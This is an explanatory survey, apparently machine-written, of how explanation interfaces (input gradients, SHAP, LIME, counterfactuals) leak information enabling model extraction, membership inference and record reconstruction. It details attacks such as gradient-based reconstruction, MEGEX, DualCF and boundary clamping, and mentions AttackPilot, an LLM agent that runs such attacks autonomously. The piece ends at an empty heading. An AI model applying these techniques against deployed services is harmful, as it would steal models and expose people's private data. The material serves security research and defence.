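# Explanation interfaces as attack surfaces for AI agents probing other AI systems

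## What an explanation interface returns and what an attacker can learn from it

An explanation interface is the part of a deployed machine-learning system that returns the reasons for a decision along with the decision itself. A bank's credit model, for instance, might return a refusal and a note that low income counted most heavily against the application. Applicants use these explanations to find out what went wrong, auditors use them to look for discrimination, and some laws require companies to provide them. Cloud companies also sell explanation services. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, customers who request explanations get a score for each input feature along with the model's outputs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a service that returns similar scores in real time.

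An explanation interface gives the same answer to anyone who can send a request, including people with no interest in the decision itself. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 articles on the conflict between privacy and explanation. It describes explanation interfaces as an additional attack surface, meaning another place where an outsider can try to get information out of a system.

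Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are models trained on past examples to assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income and savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and approve a loan when 2 × income + savings is at least 10. An applicant with income 2 and savings 1, written (2, 1), scores 5 and is refused. The decision boundary is the straight line on which the score equals 10. Real classifiers often use hundreds of variables and have curved boundaries, but the lender's rule is enough to show how the common kinds of explanation differ.

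### Kinds of explanation

An input gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the model's score changes as that feature increases slightly. For the lender's model the gradient is (2, 1), since one more unit of income adds 2 to the score and one more unit of savings adds 1. The applicant's own figures are also (2, 1), but only by coincidence, and someone at (0, 5) would get the same gradient. In a neural network the gradient varies from input to input, so it describes the model only near the given input. For an image, the gradient has an entry for every pixel, and software usually displays it as a heat map called a saliency map.

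A feature attribution gives each feature a score for its influence on one decision. Allana and colleagues distinguish two main ways to compute these scores. Backpropagation-based methods work through the layers of a neural network and often use its gradients. Perturbation-based methods change or mask parts of the input and observe how the output changes, which makes them slower but lets them work on any kind of model. LIME and SHAP, which appear repeatedly in the published attacks, are both perturbation-based.

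*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME generates many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted sum with only a few terms to the outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. One explanation can take a lot of computation. The paper describes a run with 5,000 altered copies, so the few weights that the user sees summarise 5,000 evaluations of the model.

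SHAP instead divides the gap between this output and the average output among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the method for doing this from cooperative game theory. SHAP adds features one at a time, records how the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

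Suppose the lender's average applicant has income 4 and savings 3, and so a score of 11. For the applicant at (2, 1), the SHAP value is 2 × (2 − 4) = −4 for income and 1 × (1 − 3) = −2 for savings. These add up to −6, the difference between the applicant's score of 5 and the average of 11. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The gradient here depends only on the rule, but the SHAP values also depend on the applicant's own figures, so a SHAP report is a kind of personal data even if it omits the income.

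The remaining kind is the counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it with a loan example. An applicant refused on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Ideally the explanation changes the applicant's values as little as possible. For the lender's applicant, the nearest approved point by straight-line distance is (4, 2), which scores 8 + 2 = 10. Researchers call it algorithmic recourse when a company offers such a point to a person as a change they could make to get a better decision.

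Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because the smallest change is not always the most useful one. For an applicant who can earn more but not save more, (4.5, 1) is better advice, while someone with a fixed salary would rather hear about (2, 6). Counterfactuals also appeal to companies that want to protect trade secrets, because they describe how a decision depends on outside facts without disclosing the model's internal workings. Yet all three points in the example lie on the decision boundary, and any two of them are enough to draw it for a linear rule with two features, so keeping the internals closed is a weaker protection than it first appears.

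### What attackers want and how researchers measure it

Published attacks pursue three goals: copying the model, finding out whose records the developer trained it on, and reconstructing a person's record.

Copying a model is called model extraction, and the copy is called a surrogate model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the product of someone else's expensive data and training. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a private copy to help prepare something else, such as inputs that fool the original or a test of who was in its training data. Theft can save money because, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes, cloud providers typically charge per query, and a customer with a good enough copy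 can stop paying.

These motives call for different standards of success. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer, while fidelity is the share on which it matches the target model, the deployed model under attack. If the lender wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, an accurate copy approves that borrower and a faithful copy repeats the mistake. The strictest realistic standard is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues point out that queries alone cannot establish a neural network's exact parameters, since different parameters can produce identical behaviour. Similarly, the lender's rule could be rewritten as 4 × income + 2 × savings ≥ 20 and still approve the same people.

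A fidelity figure depends on the inputs used to measure it. Suppose a crude surrogate ignores savings and approves anyone with an income of at least 4. Tested on (2, 1), (4, 2), (5, 1) and (3, 6), it agrees with the lender on the first three and wrongly refuses the last, for a fidelity of 75%. If the heavy saver is left out of the test, fidelity rises to 100%, although the surrogate is unchanged. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes the same problem with decision trees, where a copy can score well on ordinary test data and still miss whole branches that those data never reach.

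Extraction studies also report the query count, the number of requests the attacker sends. The query budget is the maximum number that the attacker's resources or the service allow. Much of the benefit of explanations to an attacker is reaching the same fidelity with fewer requests, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without a query count.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the target model's training data. Sometimes membership alone is sensitive, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that a person took part is close to knowing the diagnosis. The attack is possible because training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from, so the error tends to be lower on those examples than on new ones. A simple attack computes the model's error on a record and guesses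 "member" if it is low.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that average accuracy is a misleading score for such guesses. Average accuracy is the share of guesses that are right when tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everybody else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but the first reliably exposes some people and the second is practically useless.

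In a real example, they trained an image classifier to 92% accuracy and ran the simple low-error attack against it, which was right about 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest error, which the attack rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. The attack was good at recognising images that had not been in the training set but could not identify members with confidence.

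Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, flags about 500 members and 10 non-members. Outside the laboratory, the share of flags that are correct also depends on how common members are. If only 1,000 people in a million were in the training data, the same attack would flag about 50 members and about 1,000 non-members.

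Many papers instead give the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing attacks, but it averages over the whole curve, and more than half of the area comes from the range where the attack wrongly flags at least half of the non-members. The AUC can therefore be modest even when an attack seriously exposes a few people, or respectable even when the attack never identifies anyone with confidence.

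The third goal is reconstruction, which means recovering all or part of a private record. Oksuz and colleagues include cases where the attacker recovers only one hidden attribute, such as sex or race. They also insist on identifying whose record it is. Older work on reconstruction mostly concerned training data, but an explanation describes the input someone has just submitted and can expose it even if the model never saw it in training. An outsider who knew the lender's weight for income and the average income could work back from the SHAP value of −4 to an income of 2. Researchers measure reconstruction by the average error in the recovered values or, for pictures, by similarity to the original. The measures used for the different goals can't be converted into one another, and Oksuz and colleagues decline to rank a fidelity of 93% against an AUC of 0.93.

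### Why "black-box" is too coarse a label

Security researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the answers, and gray-box covers everything in between. Nearly every outsider who uses an explanation interface counts as a black-box attacker under these definitions. But the lender could run any of the following services without disclosing its model file, and the refused applicant at (2, 1) would learn very different things from each.

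| What the service returns | Answer for (2, 1) | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Refused | Which side of the boundary the applicant is on |
| Decision and score | Refused, 5 | How strongly the model rates the applicant |
| Decision and input gradient | Refused, (2, 1) | The weight of each feature |
| Decision and counterfactual | Refused, (4, 2) | A point on the boundary |

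Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the single label conflates what the attacker knows about the model with what the interface discloses. Calling the gradient service black-box understates how much it discloses, while calling it white-box wrongly implies access to the parameters. They propose that studies separately state the attacker's goal, prior knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction, how the attacker obtains the explanation, any additional data or knowledge, and the query budget. They also propose that studies identify the caller who sends the request, the data subject whose record it concerns, and the adversary. One person may fill all three roles in a simple extraction attack, but not in an attack on someone else's report.

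The scheme lists five ways the attacker can obtain the explanation. This is its most useful part, because it shows which precautions could work. In the most familiar, *target-released*, the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation. Most of the 25 studies assume this. A company can prevent it by switching explanations off, but the attacker may then compute an *attacker-derived* explanation from the plain predictions or from a surrogate. LIME suits this because it was designed to need only a model's outputs.

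In *secondary disclosure*, the attacker obtains a legitimate explanation prepared for somebody else, either because the data subject shares it or because the attacker intercepts it or steals it from storage. Limiting the number of queries offers little protection, because the sensitive document already exists and the attacker may have practised on explanations of their own records. With *privileged access*, the attacker uses quantities normally available only to those who train or debug the model, such as a score for how strongly each training record influenced the result. The owner may also publish a *released global artifact*, such as a small, readable model that approximates the whole classifier. Restricting queries afterwards cannot undo the release. The review's evidence for these paths is uneven, with only one study each on privileged access and released global artifacts.

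### How much the explanation itself adds

An attack that uses explanations and succeeds does not prove that the explanations caused the success. The attacker might have done nearly as well with the decisions alone. Oksuz and colleagues express the quantity of interest, marginal leakage, as a difference:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attack and M measures its success, such as by fidelity, with higher values better for the attacker. The attacker has the prediction output o, the explanation e, background knowledge K and query budget Q. The second term is for the same attacker without e. If M measures error instead, lower values are better and the sign reverses.

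Everything except e has to stay the same, because new attacks tend to improve in several ways at once. Suppose an older attack copies the lender's model with 80% fidelity from 100 decisions, and a new one reaches 95% from 100 requests by using counterfactuals and choosing its queries better. If the new attack still reaches 90% without the counterfactuals, they account for only 5 of the 15 points gained, and the better queries account for the other 10. Oksuz and colleagues cite an explanation-guided membership attack whose version without explanations also beat older methods substantially.

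Even a matched comparison depends on what counts as a query. If a service evaluates its model 5,000 times to produce one LIME explanation, then 100 explanations give the attacker a summary of 500,000 evaluations. The advantage may look enormous compared with 100 plain decisions, but it might disappear compared with 500,000. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report outside requests and, where possible, internal evaluations as well. The formula also doesn't correct for how an attack was designed. An attack built around counterfactuals may fail badly without them simply because nobody designed it to work that way, which inflates the difference. A company deciding whether to release explanations would learn more from a comparison with the best available attack that uses only predictions and has the same knowledge and budget.

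These budgets matter more when callers are automated, since a program can send many queries at little cost. *AttackPilot* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, a system based on a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps. Non-experts can use it to run membership, extraction and reconstruction attacks without human intervention for about $0.63 a run. The services it attacked returned predictions and sometimes internal representations, rather than explanations. At that price, lack of expertise is no longer much of an obstacle, so a service has to rely on limiting how many questions it answers and how much each answer contains.

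## Gradient explanations that reveal the model

Research on copying models through their explanations began with the input gradient. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) considered a hypothetical company that keeps its model secret but returns a saliency map with each prediction. They tested reconstruction on models they had trained themselves. *Cutpurse* (2026), an extraction study, credits them with being the first to show that gradient explanations are enough to reconstruct a linear model exactly.

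### Linear models

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the lender reveals every weight to the first caller who asks for a gradient, even if the model has 500 features. The caller still doesn't know that the approval threshold is 10, but a few decisions on applicants with different scores would narrow it down.

Returning a probability instead of a score does little to hide the weights. Logistic regression, a common choice for credit models, converts the weighted sum into a probability p, and the gradient of p equals the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). For an applicant with a 20% chance of approval, that factor is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so weights of (2, 1) produce a gradient of (0.32, 0.16). A caller who also sees the 20% can divide the gradient by 0.16 to recover the weights.

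Milli and colleagues point out that identifying a 784-input model of this type takes either 784 plain predictions or one prediction with its gradient. The attacker gets about as many numbers either way, but the gradient provides them all at once. The saving therefore grows with the number of features, so it is enormous for images and negligible for the lender's two-feature model.

### Networks with one hidden layer

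Neural networks are harder to copy because the gradient varies from input to input. Milli and colleagues proved a result for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The model's score is then

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Here h is the number of hidden units, A₁ holds the first unit's input weights, and w₁ is that unit's weight in the final score. With d inputs, the network has dh + h parameters.

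Such a function consists of flat pieces that meet along folds. Suppose the lender adds a bonus for savings above income, making the score max(2 × income + savings, 0) + max(savings − income, 0). For applicants whose income exceeds their savings, the second unit outputs zero and the gradient is (2, 1). For those with more savings than income, the second unit is active and the gradient is (1, 2). Moving from the first group to the second changes the gradient by (−1, 1), which is the second unit's weights.

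The proof generalises this observation. Each fold belongs to one hidden unit, and the change in the gradient across the fold gives that unit's weights, except for their sign. The proof uses the model's ordinary scores to find the signs, so the result applies to a service that returns both scores and gradients.

Under these conditions the attacker can, with high probability, recover a model that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The number of queries is of order h log h, meaning that it grows in proportion to h log h, and it does not depend on the number of inputs. With predictions alone the attacker needs at least on the order of dh queries, because each prediction supplies one number and there are dh + h unknowns. (The paper calls these prediction requests "membership queries", a term from learning theory that has nothing to do with membership inference.)

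For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. A score and a gradient together contain 785 numbers, so the attacker needs at least 100 answers of this kind. The method in the proof comes within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. By the same count, an attacker who receives only scores needs at least 78,500 answers.

The attack is still possible when the gradient is withheld. Anyone who receives precise scores can estimate the gradient by changing each input slightly and seeing how the score moves, which takes about d extra requests. Milli and colleagues show that their method still works this way, with on the order of dh log h predictions. Providing the gradient therefore reduces the number of requests by a factor of roughly d, which is about 20 for a credit model with 20 features and several hundred for a small image.

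The theorem assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors have length one, that no two point in the same direction, and that they are linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. The first two assumptions don't restrict which models the theorem covers, since anyone can rescale a unit or merge two that point the same way. Linear independence does, because it is impossible when there are more hidden units than inputs. The lender's model could have at most two hidden units, and practical networks for tabular data often have far more units than features. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left deeper networks as an open question.

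Later researchers attacked deeper networks without using gradients. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) describes how this work progressed from attacks that need the model's raw outputs to attacks that need only its class labels. It is less clear how well the label-only attacks scale. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that trained networks contain some units that are almost always active, and that the number of queries needed to switch them off can grow exponentially with the network's depth. It also offers an algorithm that handles such units.

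### Experiments on image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues gave up on exact recovery and trained a surrogate to imitate the target model. One version learned to match the target's predictions, and another learned to match its gradients as well. Both used the same kind of network and drew on the same pool of 10,000 images, which the target had not seen in training. This is close to the matched comparison needed to measure marginal leakage.

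On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the surrogate of a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the surrogate needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of 100 on both datasets.

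The advantage shrank on bigger models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image networks, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of only 10. Milli and colleagues conclude that the relative saving depends more on the model's complexity than on the task's difficulty. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so they don't show how often the copies repeated the target's mistakes.

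An attacker may not know what kind of network the target is. Gradients still helped a great deal when the attacker's copy was a more complex type of network than the target, with a hundredfold saving when a two-layer network was used to copy a one-layer model. They helped less when the copy was the simpler type, and very little when a ResNet-18 was used to copy a VGG11.

Gradients mattered most when the attacker had no suitable images and sent random noise. Ten noise queries with gradients produced an 84% accurate copy of the MNIST convolutional network, while 10,000 noise queries without gradients produced a 71% accurate one. The figures were 50% and 11% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing among ten classes would score 10%.

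### Copying a model without any real data

*MEGEX* (2021) considers an attacker who has no real images, such as someone who wants to copy a medical model but has no scans to send it. In a data-free attack, the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to turn random noise into artificial images. The target model classifies these images, and the surrogate learns from its outputs. The attacker also keeps adjusting the generator to produce images on which the target and the surrogate disagree, because the surrogate learns the most from those.

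To adjust the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement would change if an image changed slightly. That depends on the gradients of both models, but the attacker can calculate only the surrogate's. *Data-Free Model Extraction*, a project page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the US, describes the attack that MEGEX used as its baseline, which estimates the missing gradient from the predictions on slightly altered images. This requires extra queries. MEGEX reads the gradient from the explanation instead. If the explanation is a raw gradient, the generator is trained just as it would be if the attacker had the target's model file. *Cutpurse* notes that SHAP and LIME scores cannot be used this way, because they do not give a direction in which to move the input.

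Oksuz and colleagues report the results from the 2024 version of the study. On CIFAR-10, the baseline's surrogate reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61% after 20 million.

The eightfold saving may somewhat overstate how much the explanation helps. In the 2021 version, the MEGEX team's run of the baseline ended at 80.6%, although the baseline's developers had reported 88.1%. The saving would probably have been smaller against a run as good as the developers'. The MEGEX attack also receives far more data per query than the baseline. The MEGEX team defines the explanation as a separate gradient for each of the ten classes, which comes to 30,720 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with ten class scores in a plain prediction. A saliency map for the predicted class alone would contain a tenth as many numbers as the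 full explanation.

Even after the saving, the attack takes 2.5 million queries, more than 40 for each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. If a service charged $1 per thousand requests, the bill would fall from $20,000 to $2,500. At ten requests a second, the attack would take about three days instead of 23. That could be a low price for copying an expensive model, but the traffic would be easy to notice, and *MEGEX* mentions both the expense and the risk of detection. WPI considers data-free attacks a bigger threat to models that run on the user's own device, where queries are typically free and unlimited.

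### Smoothed and processed gradients

Raw gradients tend to make poor explanations because they can change sharply between nearly identical images. Services that offer gradient-based explanations therefore usually process the gradients first. SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the pixel values. Both methods are meant to make explanations more useful to people, unlike noise that an operator adds as a defence.

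In a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested whether the attack still works after this processing. On CIFAR-10, only raw gradients worked well. The surrogate's final accuracy was about 40% to 60% with SmoothGrad, depending on how many noisy copies were averaged, and about 40% with Integrated Gradients. The team had found in earlier work that SmoothGrad could hinder the surrogate's training. An attacker who noticed this could ignore the explanations and go back to estimating gradients from predictions, so processing the explanations can at most make the model as safe as it would be without them.

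The results were different on easier data. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, but so did the baseline with no explanations. Only Integrated Gradients and an untrained generator did worse. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, even the untrained generator did well, so that test provides little evidence about explanations. Miura and colleagues infer that harder data require more exact gradients, and suggest that processing an explanation for human readers may discard information an attacker needs. The inference is plausible, but it rests mainly on CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST target was also a much smaller network, so it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

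Integrated Gradients may fail because the raw gradient is hard to recover from it in deep networks. In a ReLU network, an attacker can in principle work out the raw gradient from the Integrated Gradients explanations of two almost identical inputs, provided that both lie on the same linear piece of the function. The team had managed this for networks of up to four layers but not for deep ones such as ResNet-18, whose linear pieces are too small. However, Oksuz and colleagues, citing the 2024 version, describe Integrated Gradients as useful to the attacker on Fashion-MNIST, where the 2022 experiment found that it did badly.

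Milli and colleagues had found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, even on CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because the two attacks use gradients for different purposes. Milli and colleagues train their surrogate on real images to match the target model's gradients as well as its outputs, so a smoothed gradient is still informative. MEGEX uses the gradient to generate new query images, so errors in it can spoil all the later queries. If so, smoothing offers little protection against an attacker who already has suitable images.

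Oksuz and colleagues conclude from the two studies that raw gradients can act as "near-parameter oracles", because a service that keeps its parameters secret can still nearly reveal them through its answers to queries. They add that MEGEX needed many queries, so it doesn't show that every gradient service can be exploited with few. The term fits linear models best, but also fits small ReLU networks that meet the theorem's assumptions. For deep networks, the experiments show only that gradients reduce the number of queries needed to make an approximate copy. A company deciding whether to return raw gradients should also consider that they can help reveal who was in the training data, which is a separate risk from having its model copied.

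## Copying a classifier from its counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations suit loan applications and other tabular data, where a gradient would mean little to most people. They also help attackers, who can send inputs to the target model, collect a decision and a counterfactual for each, and train a surrogate on the results. The method dates from 2020, and later researchers have mostly improved how the surrogate learns from the counterfactuals.

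### Why a point on the boundary is informative

Suppose an attacker knows only that the lender refuses the applicant at (2, 1) and approves one at (8, 6). The decision boundary passes somewhere between them, but many different rules would fit. Now the lender adds that (4, 2) would have been enough. If that is the closest approved point, the attacker learns that the boundary passes through (4, 2) and that the lender refuses everyone closer to (2, 1) than (4, 2) is.

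The direction of the change also reveals the slope of the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) prove in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the straight line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets a smooth decision boundary at a right angle. A circle centered on the input (2, 1) that just reaches its counterfactual (4, 2) shows why. The boundary can't enter the circle, because then there would be a closer counterfactual. It therefore only touches the circle at (4, 2), and a line that touches a circle without entering it is at a right angle to the radius. The line through (4, 2) at a right angle to the radius is 2 × income + savings = 10, which is the lender's exact rule. If the boundary is curved, the line found this way is a good approximation only near the counterfactual.

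Most of the attacks don't use this geometry and train the surrogate on the counterfactual as another labelled example. The counterfactual is still more useful than a random example. Almost any rough copy of the lender's model would approve the applicant at (8, 6), so that label adds little information, but a copy with its boundary in the wrong place is likely to make mistakes near (4, 2), where a label can help correct it.

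Research on model compression supports this. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compares a student trained on ordinary examples with one trained on the same total number of examples, half of them ordinary and half their counterfactuals. The second student's boundary was closer to the teacher's. *COFFEQA* (2026) extends the idea to question answering and warns that examples near the teacher's boundary can make distillation considerably worse. To prevent this, it pairs those examples with counterfactuals, so that the training data covers both sides of the boundary.

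### The first attack

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs were the first to study this kind of copying, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020). They trained small neural networks on three public datasets and then attacked the networks. Adult Income contains US census records from 1994, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of offenders in Florida, and the model predicts who will reoffend within two years. Default Credit covers credit card customers in Taiwan, some of whom defaulted.

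The attacker's knowledge of the training data varied across three cases. In the easiest, the attacker had real records from the same source. In the middle case, the attacker knew how common each value of each attribute was (the marginal distributions) but not which values tend to go together. Such an attacker might know how many people are married and how many are under 20 without knowing that few people are both. In the hardest case, the attacker knew neither and drew every attribute at random from its possible range, which sometimes produced unrealistic people.

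| Attacker's knowledge of the Adult data | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Real records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Marginal distributions only | 86% | about 93% |
| None | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the target's architecture made little difference. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can train several kinds of network on the same answers and keep the best one, without sending more queries. No query depends on earlier answers, so the attacker can send them all in one batch.

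For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues ran a traditional attack on the Adult model with 8,059 real records and no explanations, and it reached 81% fidelity. Even the attacker who knew nothing about the data exceeded that with 1,000 queries, although the traditional attack had eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the distribution.

However, this baseline was very weak. On the Adult data, its surrogate was 76% accurate, but by Dissanayake and Dutta's count about 76% of the people earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always gave that answer would have done about as well. Likewise, on Default Credit the surrogate was 78% accurate and about 78% of customers did not default. On both datasets, the surrogate had probably learned little except to give the more common answer.

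Aïvodji and colleagues note that imbalanced classes are a problem for traditional attacks. Their attack avoids this because every counterfactual belongs to the opposite class from its query, which balances the surrogate's training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this balance, which an attacker could also arrange without explanations. Each query also yields two labelled points, so 1,000 queries provide 2,000 examples. The experiment shows that counterfactuals are enough to make a faithful copy, but the gap between 81% and 94% is a poor estimate of how much more the explanations leak than predictions alone.

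Better evidence comes from *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022), whose real datasets had roughly equal classes. Attacks that used counterfactuals still beat those that used only the classifier's decisions when queries were few. The gap narrowed as queries increased, because enough decisions alone will also train a good surrogate.

### Several counterfactuals per query

Many systems return several counterfactuals per query, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. Aïvodji and colleagues used DiCE, a popular tool that looks for counterfactuals close to the original input but different from one another. The surrogate's fidelity rose as the service went from returning one counterfactual per query to three, five and seven.

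The lender's three suggestions, (4, 2), (4.5, 1) and (2, 6), give an attacker points on different parts of the boundary from a single query. Three nearly identical suggestions would be much less useful to both the attacker and the applicant.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from variety and how much from quantity. In a further test, Aïvodji and colleagues fixed the number of counterfactuals at five and changed how strongly DiCE favoured closeness and variety. Fidelity tended to rise as they increased both settings, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of closeness.

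Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that realistic explanations and secrecy will often conflict, since people need robust and diverse explanations, which reveal more about the model. Diversity does conflict with secrecy. A lender that returns only one suggestion reveals less to an attacker, but it also withholds options from an applicant who cannot raise their salary. The evidence on realism is mixed. When Dissanayake and Dutta tested several ways of generating counterfactuals, a method designed to make them realistic led to some of the least faithful copies.

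### The boundary shift

A classifier usually places its boundary well away from the training examples on both sides, because this tends to work better on new data. This puts the boundary in the wrong place when one of the examples is a counterfactual. If a surrogate learns from the refused applicant at (2, 1) and the approved counterfactual at (4, 2), it will tend to put its boundary about halfway between them, at (3, 1.5). That point scores 7.5 under the lender's rule, so the surrogate will approve people with scores between 7.5 and 10 whom the lender would refuse.

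The error grows as the query gets farther from the boundary. An applicant with no income or savings, at (0, 0), has the same closest counterfactual, (4, 2). Halfway between them is (2, 1), so the surrogate's threshold falls to 5. Wang and colleagues call this the decision boundary shift. Because the attacker picks the first queries without knowing where the boundary is, the size of the shift depends on luck, and the copy can differ a lot from one attempt to the next. More queries reduce the problem but cost more and are easier to notice.

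The shift is worst when the service explains refusals but not approvals. Many services work this way because successful applicants rarely ask how they could have failed. All the counterfactuals then lie just inside the approved region, while the refused applicants may be far from it, so the errors are all in the same direction. If the service explains both decisions, the errors partly cancel out.

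### Asking for the counterfactual of a counterfactual

Wang and colleagues' DualCF attack submits each counterfactual as a new query and receives a second counterfactual, just across the decision boundary on the original side. It trains the surrogate on both counterfactuals. They are at similar distances from the classifier's boundary, so a surrogate boundary halfway between them is approximately correct.

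Suppose the lender's software leaves a safety margin of one point on either side of the threshold. The applicant at (2, 1) receives (4.4, 2.2), which scores 11. If the attacker submits that point, the software returns (3.6, 1.8), which scores 9. The midpoint between the two returned points is (4, 2), exactly on the boundary. The margin does not protect the model, because it is the same on both sides and cancels out.

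Wang and colleagues tested DualCF on small neural networks, using two artificial datasets and three real ones. The real data covered borrowers at risk of financial distress, US home-equity loans (the HELOC dataset) and Boston house prices. They compared DualCF with two attacks that used only decisions and with the method of Aïvodji and colleagues, averaging 100 runs for each number of queries. DualCF produced the most faithful copies when queries were few, and its results generally varied less between runs. A version called DualCFX, which also kept the original queries in the training data, did slightly better.

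DualCF needs two explanations for each starting point, so it would reach a limit on explanations sooner than an attack that needs one. It also needs the service to explain approvals, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. They suggest explaining decisions in only one direction as a possible countermeasure.

### Clamping the boundary

Dissanayake and Dutta showed that an attacker can correct much of the shift, even with one-sided explanations, by changing the surrogate's loss function. Ordinary training rewards the surrogate for giving a counterfactual an ever higher chance of approval, which pushes the boundary away from the counterfactual. Their clamping loss removes that reward once the chance reaches about 50%. The refused examples still push the boundary away from themselves, but the counterfactuals push back only once the boundary reaches them. The boundary therefore tends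 to settle near the counterfactuals, which is where the target's boundary is.

A simpler correction would be to label each counterfactual "50% likely to be approved" and train as usual. Dissanayake and Dutta found that this worked less well. Some counterfactuals lie well inside the approved region, and the label penalises the surrogate for correctly giving them a high probability of approval. This shifts the boundary too far the other way.

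They tested clamping on Adult, COMPAS, Default Credit and HELOC, with 400 queries and explanations for refusals only. They compared it with ordinary training on the same kind of data, as in the 2020 attack. They measured fidelity on real test records and on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. The table gives averages over 100 runs in which the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

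| Dataset | Real records, ordinary training | Real records, clamping | Random inputs, ordinary training | Random inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Default Credit | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| HELOC | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The four datasets had roughly equal classes, in two cases because Dissanayake and Dutta had balanced them, so these figures don't have the problem of the 2020 baseline. But both attackers received counterfactuals, so the difference between their results measures the value of better training, not how much the explanations leaked.

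A separate comparison with DualCFX suggests how much one-sided explanations protect a model. On HELOC with 100 starting queries, DualCFX reached 97% fidelity on real records by using explanations for both groups. Clamping reached 98% with the same data but only 90% when the service explained refusals alone. On Default Credit, the corresponding figures were 99%, 99% and 94%. Some of the drop occurs because one-sided explanations also provide fewer training examples. Explaining only refusals therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it, and applicants lose little.

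### How the error falls with more counterfactuals

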